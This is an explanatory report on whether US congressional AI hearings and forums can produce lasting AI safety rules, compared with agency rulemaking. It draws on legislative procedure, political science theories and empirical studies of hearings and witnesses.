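# Whether congressional AI forums and hearings can produce lasting AI safety rules, compared with agency rulemaking

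## How hearings, forums, statutes and agency rules differ

In the United States, binding federal rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence can come from Congress, which passes statutes, or from a federal agency, which can issue regulations if a statute gives it that power. Congress has held many hearings on AI, and in autumn 2023 senators invited company heads, researchers and advocates to nine closed "AI Insight Forums". By December 2026 Congress had passed no general AI safety statute. Whether such meetings can lead to lasting rules, and whether agencies do any better, depends partly on who makes the decision, by what vote, and who can later reverse it.

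In this comparison, an AI safety rule is a legal duty on those who develop or deploy AI systems, meant to prevent serious harm and backed by a penalty. A testing duty might require a developer to check before release whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. A reporting duty might require the developer to tell a federal office within 72 hours of learning that someone had stolen a model. A licensing duty would go further and forbid anyone to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power without a government permit. Copyright law and subsidies for chip factories also affect the AI industry, but they are not safety rules in this sense.

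### Hearings, forums and what they leave behind

A hearing is a formal session of a congressional committee at which witnesses testify and members question them. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, distinguishes four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, which may not have been written yet. Oversight hearings review how agencies carry out existing law, investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. In practice the types overlap. All are open to the public and press unless the committee closes one under its chamber's rules.

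A committee does not have to draft a bill or take any other action after a hearing, and if it does draft a bill, it does not have to use the testimony. A bill can also advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

Most witnesses come by invitation, but committees can compel unwilling witnesses with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), most House committees let the chair decide whether to authorise a subpoena, while Senate chairs usually need the agreement of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. On the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation, the chair can proceed unless the ranking member objects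 within 72 hours, excluding weekends. After an objection, the chair needs a committee vote. In the House, only the full chamber can authorise enforcement of a subpoena.

A forum is an informal meeting of legislators with invited experts, outside committee procedure. House and Senate rules give subpoena power to committees and subcommittees, not to forums, so guests attend voluntarily. The organisers also decide how much the public learns about the meeting.

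A hearing normally leaves a fuller record. According to ProQuest's guide *Committee Hearings*, a published hearing usually contains witnesses' statements, the transcript of questions and answers, exhibits, and letters from people who did not appear. Most volumes come out six months to a year after the hearing, but some take two years or more, and some are never published because each committee decides whether to publish. Video and written testimony usually go online much sooner. Heitshusen notes that Senate rules encourage, but do not require, committees to have hearings on a bill printed before the full chamber considers it.

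To advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, where members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A committee report often accompanies the bill. It explains the provisions and the committee's changes, and includes the recorded votes and a cost estimate. Judges sometimes quote these reports, even though they are not law.

None of these steps creates a legal duty for an AI company, except that a subpoenaed witness must comply. The Supreme Court explained the constitutional reason in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials suspended his deportation under a power that Congress had delegated to the attorney general. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions by resolution, and the House did so in December 1975, without debate or a recorded vote. The Court struck down this arrangement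 because the House's vote had the effect of "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside the legislative branch. Congress can do that only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Constitution makes a few exceptions, such as impeachment and the Senate's approval of treaties. If a vote of the whole House cannot bind people outside the legislative branch, neither can a committee hearing or a forum.

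### From bill to statute

Any member of either chamber can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. A House bill that spans several subjects may go to several committees, each working on its own portion. The Senate nearly always sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates. These referral practices matter for AI, which touches commerce, the courts, defence and homeland security. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup. A bill that clears markup joins a list of bills eligible for a vote, but many on that list never get one.

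In the House, a determined majority can usually pass the bills it wants. Most bills that reach the floor pass under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote. For contested bills, the majority's leaders set special terms of debate, and passage takes only a simple majority.

Bills are harder to pass in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore delay a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To end debate, senators can use a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (normally 60 senators), consideration is limited to 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass, but 41 senators can in effect stop most bills by refusing to vote for cloture.

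Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, still short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and they are divided over whether to change the rule, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*. Fifty-one senators could change it by setting a new precedent, but Chuck Schumer, re-elected as the Democrats' Senate leader on December 1, has not committed either way since the elections, according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, but strict rules limit what they may contain beyond spending and taxes, so a duty to test AI models would fit badly. An AI safety statute will therefore almost certainly need votes from both parties.

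Both chambers must then agree on identical text, by trading amendments or negotiating a compromise in a conference committee. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, so AI bills still pending when the current one ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

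A statute can set duties directly. It can also override state laws on the same subject (preemption) or give an agency the power to write binding rules that fill in the details (delegation).

### How an agency makes a rule

An agency can issue a binding rule only under authority that Congress has delegated to it, whether in an old statute or a new one, and it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agencies usually use notice-and-comment rulemaking, under section 553 of that Act. A Congressional Research Service legal overview describes the steps.

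An agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and give either its proposed terms or a description of the issues. Anyone may then submit written data, views or arguments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but a court can later find that the opportunity to comment was inadequate. The agency must consider the comments, but it has to answer only those that courts would regard as significant. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

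Under an order President Clinton issued in 1993, agencies must also send significant proposed and final rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review before publication. If a rule is economically significant, the agency must show that its benefits justify its costs. People who object to a final rule can sue, and a judge will consider, among other things, whether the agency acted arbitrarily. A rule that survives this process has the same force as an act of Congress, according to LSU Law's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making*.

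An agency can skip notice and comment if it has "good cause", though courts read that exception narrowly. Section 553 does not apply to military and foreign affairs functions, or to grants and contracts, and these exemptions cover a fair amount of the government's own work with AI. Agencies can also issue interpretive rules and policy statements without notice and comment, but these do not have the force of law. Developers would be free to ignore a guidance document on testing AI models, for example.

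Formal rulemaking, under sections 556 and 557, is much closer to a trial. The hearing takes place inside the agency and is unrelated to congressional hearings. An agency official or administrative law judge presides, hears evidence, and can administer oaths and issue subpoenas. Parties may cross-examine witnesses when a full account of the facts requires it, but they may not lobby the decision-makers in private. Whoever proposes the rule bears the burden of proof, and the rule must rest on substantial evidence in the whole record. Agencies rarely use formal rulemaking, because the Supreme Court has held that it is required only when Congress explicitly calls for a rule "on the record".

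People often use "formal rulemaking" to mean any official agency rulemaking, as opposed to guidance or a press release. That loose sense covers both procedures and causes much confusion. This section compares congressional forums and hearings mainly with notice and comment, which agencies use to issue the vast majority of their rules.

Agencies can hold something like a forum through negotiated rulemaking. The agency convenes a committee, generally of no more than 25 people, from the groups with the most at stake, and the committee tries to agree on a draft rule. The agency must announce the committee's duties and proposed membership in the Federal Register and let the public comment on them. As with a congressional forum, the committee's conclusions are not binding. The difference is that the agency already has the power to turn a draft into law through notice and comment.

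### How rules come undone

An agency generally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal or amend a rule. A new administration that dislikes an AI safety rule therefore cannot repeal it immediately, though it can start the process on its first day.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to overturn agency rules. Agencies must submit a new rule to Congress and to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures against it, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. A resolution of disapproval needs only a simple majority in each chamber, so a filibuster cannot block it. If the president signs the resolution, the rule loses all force, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it.

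Presidents normally veto resolutions to overturn their own agencies' rules, so the Act mostly threatens rules that an outgoing administration finished late. A lookback provision gives a new Congress a fresh period to review those rules. Congress had overturned 20 rules by 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, including 16 in the Congress of 2017–2018, after the White House had changed parties.

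It is less clear how much the bar on similar rules restrains agencies. The Act does not define "substantially the same", and most courts have read the Act as barring judges from reviewing such questions. By early 2021, agencies had reissued two disapproved rules, one from the Department of Labor and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*. Congress could disapprove a reissued rule a second time.

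Two other instruments bypass both Congress and the notice-and-comment process. In a voluntary accord, companies make promises to the government but face no legal penalty for breaking them. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. The next president can revoke it immediately or leave it in place. Clinton's order on reviewing rules was still in effect under the fourth president to hold office since he signed it (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

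| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Nobody outside Congress, apart from subpoenaed witnesses | Nothing to undo | Does not arise |
| Forum | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Does not arise |
| Voluntary accord | Nobody in law | Any company that signed it | At once |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; companies only through powers that agencies already have | The president or a successor; Congress by statute; a court | At once, if a president chooses |
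| Agency rule | Everyone the rule covers | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto; a court | Slowly by rulemaking; within weeks under the Congressional Review Act, if the rule is recent |
| Statute | Everyone the statute covers | Congress, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional | As slowly as any bill, usually with 60 Senate votes |

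### What makes a rule durable

In this report, a rule is "lasting" if it is binding, survives a change of government, and can be updated. Age alone is not enough, since a rule can stay on the books for decades and do nothing.

A measure is binding only if it creates an obligation that someone can enforce against an unwilling company. Hearings, forums and voluntary accords create no such obligation, whatever influence they have.

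To survive a change of government, a policy must outlast both a new president and a new majority in Congress. An executive order lasts only if the next president chooses to keep it. Agency rules have some protection because repealing them takes a new rulemaking, which opponents can challenge in court. Statutes have the most protection, since the 60-vote Senate threshold that makes an AI statute hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

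Agency rules, however, are easier to update than statutes. If Congress writes into a statute that developers must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, only another statute can change that threshold, and a threshold that covers the most dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later. An agency can revise its own rule through notice and comment. A statute that imposes the duty to test and lets an agency set the threshold could therefore meet all three conditions, if the agency keeps the staff and the will to revise it.

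## Theories of why a hearing or forum might lead to law

A committee need not act after a hearing, so a hearing that leads to a statute must change what legislators pay attention to, what they know, or what they gain by acting. Political scientists have theories about each of these changes and about why some laws last.

### Attention and timing

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three "streams" that move through government largely independently. The problem stream contains conditions that policymakers have come to believe need action. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a major event or public feedback on an existing programme can add a condition to this stream. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes for years. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood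 and changes of personnel. Major change becomes possible when the three streams briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window.

Proposals usually have to exist before a policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out new options, and that most windows close unused. A hearing on AI could therefore help by keeping the problem in view and by giving the sponsor of an existing bill a chance to build support for it. A forum would probably come too early if its guests all agreed that Congress should do something but nobody had yet drafted a bill.

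Kingdon's theory is more useful for forecasting than for explaining past failures, since anyone can explain a failed bill by saying that the streams did not meet. If Kingdon was right, Congress is most likely to pass an AI safety statute if an incident or an election occurs when a bill already has detailed text and supporters in both parties.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal in a short time. In *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, True, Jones and Baumgartner compare this pattern to the long stable periods and sudden shifts that some biologists see in evolution. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists who are often content with things as they are. Occasionally a surge of attention brings in new participants, and the old arrangement breaks down.

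Institutions also slow the response. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that this friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A committee chair can schedule a hearing on AI within weeks, while a statute can take years. Rising concern should therefore produce many hearings well before it produces a law, so several years of hearings without a statute would not show that Congress will never act.

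The push may also come from outside Washington. Baumgartner and Jones cite welfare reform, where the states led, and tobacco, where most of the action grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied these local innovations until they became national changes. AI rules could spread the same way, with Congress acting only after several states have.

### Being seen to act

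David Mayhew, in the 1974 book *Congress*, offers a less hopeful explanation for hearings. Mayhew assumes that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, and argues that they therefore advertise their names, claim credit for benefits, and take positions. Members can most easily claim credit for something local, like a dam. Claiming credit for a large national law is hard because hundreds of other members also supported it and voters cannot easily check who did what. Taking a position avoids this problem. Mayhew writes that "the position itself is the political commodity," so a member only has to make a statement that voters like.

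A senator who questions a chief executive sternly about AI on camera benefits politically that day, whether or not a bill follows. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) quotes Mayhew's remark that politicians are often rewarded for "taking positions rather than achieving effects". Introducing a bill can bring the same reward. One House member whom Mayhew quotes introduced about 60 bills a year and liked being able to tell critics about trying to fix a problem back in 1954. A long list of AI bills is therefore weak evidence that Congress is close to passing one.

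Mayhew's theory does allow for Congress to pass laws. Interest groups follow committee work closely enough to reward the members responsible. In the 1960s, for example, postal unions gave money and volunteers to members who backed them on pay. Elections can also persuade members that a position is popular. In 1937 a minimum wage bill was stuck in the House Rules Committee until two Senate candidates who supported it won their primaries easily. House members then rushed to sign a petition to force the bill to the floor, and it later passed. By this reasoning, a few elections decided by AI safety would do more than hearings to get a statute passed.

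Members have much less to gain from a closed forum, because voters cannot watch them. Those who attend may be there to learn, but Mayhew's theory also implies that attendance will be poor.

### Learning from interested witnesses

Other theorists take the official purpose of hearings, gathering information, more seriously. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why a chamber would agree to limit its power to amend a committee's bill. In their model, nobody knows at first what a policy will do, but the committee can find out with effort. The chamber sees whether the committee made that effort, but not what it learned.

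If the chamber can amend a bill freely, it may suspect that the committee has skewed the bill towards its own preferences, and rewrite it. The committee then gains little from expertise and often does not acquire it. If the chamber must accept or reject the bill without changes, the committee has more influence and more reason to study the subject. The chamber usually gains too, even though the bill is closer to what the committee wants. This arrangement fails when the two want very different things or when expertise is too hard to acquire.

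AI is technical, so developing expertise in it takes a lot of effort. A committee should be most willing to make that effort when members expect their bill to survive on the floor. House leaders can help by restricting amendments, but Senate leaders usually need other senators' agreement to do so. A forum has no bill to report, so learning about AI does not give its organisers this influence over legislation.

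Committees in turn depend on witnesses who have their own interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a somewhat different outcome. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple numerical version that also fits a decision about AI.

Suppose a senator must decide how powerful an AI model has to be before the law requires its developer to test it. The threshold runs from 0, which covers every model, to 1, which covers almost none. The best threshold for the public is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A company executive knows the best threshold, but the senator does not. The senator's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen threshold and the best one. Without advice, the senator should choose 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

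Now suppose the executive always wants a threshold 0.1 higher than the best one, so that the duty covers fewer models. The senator knows this but cannot check what the executive says, and the executive can lie without penalty. The senator therefore cannot rely on an exact figure. If the senator believed it, the executive would add 0.1 to the best threshold, and if the senator subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the executive would add 0.2.

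Vague advice can still be honest. Suppose the executive can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The senator then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the best threshold is exactly 0.3, the executive would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The executive prefers 0.15 if the best threshold is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if it is higher, and so has no reason to lie. The expected loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

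With two messages, the dividing line is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, and at 0.25 or above the executive's words convey no information. The last column below shows the loss if the senator instead let someone with the same knowledge and bias decide. That person would always miss the best threshold by exactly the bias, so the loss is the bias squared.

| Bias | Most informative honest advice | Senator's expected loss with advice | Loss if the biased expert decides |
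|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Three messages | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | Two messages, divided at 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | Two messages, divided at 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |

The model suggests that when company executives testify, "low" is the more informative message because it narrows the answer to a smaller range. An executive who admits that a strict rule is needed tells senators more than one who says a light rule will do, but only if senators know which kind of rule the executive prefers. A large company might want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply, and senators should then be as skeptical of its call for regulation as of another company's objections.

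These figures are also a best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which advice conveys nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). If senators ignore testimony, witnesses have no reason to make it informative, and senators are then right to ignore it.

The last column shows that at every bias above zero in the table, the senator does better by delegating the decision than by making it based on advice. This gives Congress a reason to delegate. It would not let an AI company write its own rules, but it could delegate to an expert agency with slightly different aims. The argument depends on the agency knowing as much as the companies do, and on its aims staying close to those of Congress after a new president appoints its leaders.

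Real hearings differ from the model in several ways, most of which help the senator. For example, committees can call more than one expert. *A model of expertise* (2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. It finds that the second adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth. Several AI company heads who all want lighter rules would therefore teach senators little more than one of them could, while a company head and a well-informed critic who can answer each other might teach them a great deal. So the mix of views at the 2023 forums matters more than the number of guests.

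Experts can also be honest about comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale can truthfully say which of two products is better, because either sale pays the same. An executive who opposes all regulation might likewise answer honestly when asked whether AI poses a greater danger in biology or in hacking, if neither answer would hurt the company more than the other.

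The problem changes further when senators can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale with people who can lie without penalty at one end and people who can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. If senators know that a company has tested its model for dangerous abilities, they can treat a refusal to share the results as a bad sign, which gives companies with good results a reason to publish them. Hearings can come closer than forums to the end where lying is impossible, because a committee can put witnesses under oath and subpoena documents, though it still needs staff who know which documents to ask for.

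A hearing may matter even if the committee learns nothing from it. In *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) show that because hearings are costly, a committee's decision to hold one can inform the rest of the chamber. In *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a hearing signals to a federal agency how determined a committee is to pass a bill overruling it, and the agency may then compromise before any bill passes. Hearings could influence AI rules this way without a new statute, but only where an agency already has the power to make those rules.

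### Why some laws last

Terry Moe, a political scientist, argues that the politics of passing a law can cripple the agency that carries it out. The winners know they may lose power, so they bind the agency with detailed requirements that their opponents could not easily undo. They also often need votes from some opponents, who bargain for a weaker agency. The student notes in Wikisum's *Moe* quote his warning that hostile groups keep looking for chances to impose structures that "inhibit the agency's performance". An AI safety statute would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors might have to accept a small budget, an expiry date or extra grounds for lawsuits. Even if the law were hard to repeal, these concessions could leave it with little effect.

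McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (2005), in *The Political Economy of Law*, see procedure more as a tool for the winning political coalition. They theorize that elected officials design procedures to shape what agencies, courts and later politicians decide. For example, a statute might require an agency to consult outside safety researchers or publish companies' test results. The groups that backed the law would then keep their influence after their allies in Congress lost their seats.

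This does not always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to the doctors the reform was meant to help. An AI agency might likewise respond more to the companies it regulates than to the people the law was meant to protect.

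Agencies are less permanent than many people assume. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that 62% of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had come to an end. A change in who held power was one of the main causes.

Eric Patashnik studies how a law changes the politics around it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that policies tend to last when they create supporters, lead people or companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide opponents. Medicare is a standard example. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits.

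AI safety rules lack an obvious constituency, because people can't tell when a testing requirement has spared them from a disaster. Support might have to come from businesses, such as firms that sell testing services, or developers that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to avoid the expense. Even business support may not be enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a vocal group of beneficiaries, but that they lost to more determined opponents.

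### Where the theories disagree

Mayhew and Kingdon would expect different results from a burst of hearings on AI. If Mayhew is right and position taking is the main motive, members will make statements and introduce bills, but few bills will reach a markup, even when workable text is available. If Kingdon is right, ready text should make a visible difference, and the bills that pass will mostly be ones drafted before attention peaked. Baumgartner and Jones's theory is harder to refute in a few years because it allows for a long wait before a large, sudden change.

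The information theories imply that hearings should influence legislation more than closed forums do when the experts disagree, the evidence can be checked and the committee is ready to write a bill. If closed forums have produced as much law as these hearings, information probably does not explain why meetings lead to law.

Once a law or rule is in effect, a change in who holds power can test these theories. A statute that stays in force while its agency loses staff and stops enforcing it would fit Moe's theory. If the coalition that passed the statute loses power and the agency still follows that coalition's aims, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast have the better explanation. Patashnik's theory would gain support if AI companies defended a safety rule against a new administration that wanted to repeal it.

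## Statistical studies of hearings, witnesses and commissions

Researchers can check some of these theories by counting how often committees discuss actual proposals and recording whom they invite to testify. Political scientists have classified tens of thousands of hearings. Their data provide good evidence of what committees do, but much weaker evidence on whether hearings lead to laws.

### Fewer hearings about proposals

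Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, classified 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all committee hearings in that period. They worked from published summaries and left out Senate hearings on nominations. In some hearings, committees considered whether a problem needed action. In others, they reviewed how an existing policy was working or examined a proposed solution, which could be a bill or a regulation.

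Overall, 44% of the hearings examined a proposed solution. That share fell significantly in 12 of 19 issue areas. It fell fastest in science and technology, by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress, but the exact rate is uncertain because the sample includes only 309 science and technology hearings, or roughly 15 per Congress. Over the same years, a growing share of science and technology hearings explored a subject instead of presenting only one side, though a hearing needed only one dissenting witness to count as exploring it.

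That is not necessarily a failure, since a committee may have good reasons to study new problems or supervise agencies instead. But Lewallen and colleagues give an example of what a committee can miss when it holds a poor hearing on a bill. In 2015 a Senate committee heard from four senators and four advocates about a bill against human trafficking. All four advocates supported it, and none discussed its text in much detail. Democrats did not notice until the bill was about to reach the floor that it limited spending on abortion services. The Senate passed the bill 99–0 after a long partisan fight.

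Lewallen's *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* links the decline in lawmaking to party leaders' growing control of the agenda. The record of committee chairs fits this explanation. Vanderbilt University (2021) reports that from the 1970s through the 1990s, the average House committee chair sponsored 3.6 bills per Congress that became law, nearly three times the recent figure. It traces much of the drop to the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich and the new Republican majority moved power from committees to party leaders.

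Party leaders can also pass a major bill without a hearing on it. In 2017 Republicans passed a rewrite of the tax code in both chambers in five weeks. The Senate Finance Committee had held hearings on tax reform in earlier years, but no committee held one on that bill. So even if testimony persuades a committee chair that AI developers need safety rules, the chair still has to persuade the party's leaders.

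### Who testifies and what they contribute

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses the largest dataset on witnesses, covering 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were federal officials, about 9% came from corporations, and 8% came from think tanks and universities. Committees now hear from about a fifth as many witnesses as they did at the peak in the late 1970s.

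Ban and colleagues measured how much of each witness's testimony in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 consisted of words associated with analysis. Officials and researchers scored highest, while religious groups and citizens who represented no organisation scored lowest. The gap was small. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used only 32 more of these words than one of these citizens. The measure also does not distinguish good analysis from bad, so a misleading argument in technical language would score well.

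After accounting for differences between committees, subjects and years, Ban and colleagues found that House hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses from a wider range of groups, and a larger share from labour unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Hearings without a bill had larger shares of officials, researchers and company representatives. They conclude that committees first learn about a subject and later find out who would support or oppose a particular bill. On this view, general hearings on AI are a normal early stage, but a committee that never moves on to a bill will learn little about whether one could pass.

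Party politics also affects who gets invited to testify. When the president's opponents control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by two. The drop in officials occurs mainly on subjects the president has made a priority. If AI is one of them, a House majority opposed to the president will probably call fewer government experts.

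Committees also need some expertise of their own to find good witnesses. The Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency inside Congress, advised committees on science and emerging technologies until Republicans abolished it in 1995. Researchers' share of witnesses then fell by at least 24% in the two House committees that had relied on it most, compared with the trend in other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find experts and judge competing claims. However, the evidence comes from only two committees, and the same reforms also cut committee staff throughout the House.

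### Grandstanding

Members use many of their questions at hearings to convey political messages rather than to get information. Park used the same House transcripts to score how strongly members' statements conveyed such messages, and low-scoring statements were mostly procedural or requests for information. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members who grandstanded more in hearings tended to do better at the next election, which is consistent with Mayhew's theory of position taking.

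Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, looked for party differences in questions from 16,130 House and Senate hearings going back to 2003. Their software predicted the questioner's party from a question's wording with 59% accuracy, eight percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. Accuracy was close to chance in some committees and above 70% in others. Most questions therefore give little sign of the questioner's party, but they may still be insincere, since members of both parties can grandstand in similar words.

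The format of hearings may encourage this behaviour. The chair of one U.S. House committee complained in the 2021–2022 Congress that most hearings are structured to prevent thoughtful discussion. Members sit in rows divided by party, often looking at the backs of each other's heads, with the witnesses below them. The committee was trying a different seating plan that day.

### Hearings on AI

The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. There were still 102 in 2025. General AI governance was the most common subject, followed by national security and defence.

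The mix of witnesses also changed:

| Type of witness | 2017–2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Other, including civil society and nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

The 2017–2018 shares are based on few witnesses, so the size of the change is uncertain, but officials and academics together fell from 61% of witnesses to 25%. Testimony from these groups scored as the most analytical in Ban and colleagues' study. Some researchers at nonprofits probably fall under "other", so the loss of analytical testimony may be smaller than it looks. Industry witnesses also know things about frontier models that few outsiders do, though several witnesses with the same bias add little to one another's testimony.

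In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied what witnesses and senators said at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators often repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. Senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

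This is evidence that industry's language spread, but not that it changed what senators were willing to pass. Leach chose representative quotations and did not compare senators' views before and after the hearings, so some senators may have held these views already. Leach also gives inconsistent witness figures, counting 21 people in one place and describing industry as ten of 16 participants in another. The subcommittee did hear from critics. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, testified after signing a public letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen.

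Researchers could next trace phrases from this testimony into AI bills, since earlier case studies cited by Ban and colleagues found that information from hearings had affected the content of legislation.

### Effects on agencies and presidents

The best evidence that hearings change anything is about their effect on agencies. In 2000, after Firestone tire failures had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress gave the federal road safety agency until mid-2002 to set up a system for reporting defects. The agency was slow to act, and members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in 2002. The agency finished the first phase of the system nine months later.

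To find out whether hearings make a difference, Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether the criticism came up again the following year. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar problems that did not. Feinstein estimates that hearings stop about 47 problems a year from recurring, while an average of 239 continue.

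These results have two main limits. First, a problem can disappear from the data because critics lost interest, not because the agency fixed it. Second, Feinstein found that committees are most likely to hold a hearing when Congress could credibly threaten the agency with a new law, so hearings without such a threat may do less. Even an effective hearing of this kind only gets an agency to use powers it already has.

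Robert McGrath found that committees held more oversight hearings when they disagreed with the agency they oversaw. McGrath identified these hearings by searching their descriptions for words such as "review", "report" and "impact", a method that Ban and colleagues also used. Such searches can pick up hearings that have little to do with supervising an agency. MacDonald (2023) examined transcripts from more than 2,700 hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee between 1969 and 2018 and found that a substantial share of the hearings not about legislation contained no agency oversight.

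Hearings can also put pressure on the president. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found that committees investigate the executive branch more under divided government, and that presidents' approval ratings tend to fall when investigative hearings increase. A scandal could cause both the hearings and the fall, so they also ran a survey experiment, which supported the idea that investigations themselves lower approval. A president facing hearings about an AI disaster would have a reason to act, but the quickest response would be an executive order rather than a lasting rule.

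### Why hearings and laws go together

Committees tend to hold hearings on bills that already have a good chance of becoming law, so a higher passage rate among bills with hearings would be easy to find but would not show that hearings help. Ban and colleagues note that a chair who holds a hearing on a specific bill has usually decided that attention to the bill serves the chair's own goals.

Suppose members introduce 1,000 AI bills, 100 of which have party leaders' support. Each of those 100 has a 20% chance of becoming law, and each of the other 900 has a 1% chance. Hearings don't change these chances. Committees hold hearings on 80 of the bills with leaders' support and 100 of the others.

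| | Bills | Expected laws | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hearing | 180 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 9.4% |
| Without a hearing | 820 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1.5% |

Bills with hearings are more than six times as likely to become law as bills without them, even though the hearings did not affect whether the bills passed. A researcher who knew which bills had leaders' support could compare bills with the same support and would find that hearings had no effect. But much of that support is private. Researchers can account for whether the sponsor chairs a committee or how many members of each party support the bill, but not for a promise a leader made in a conversation.

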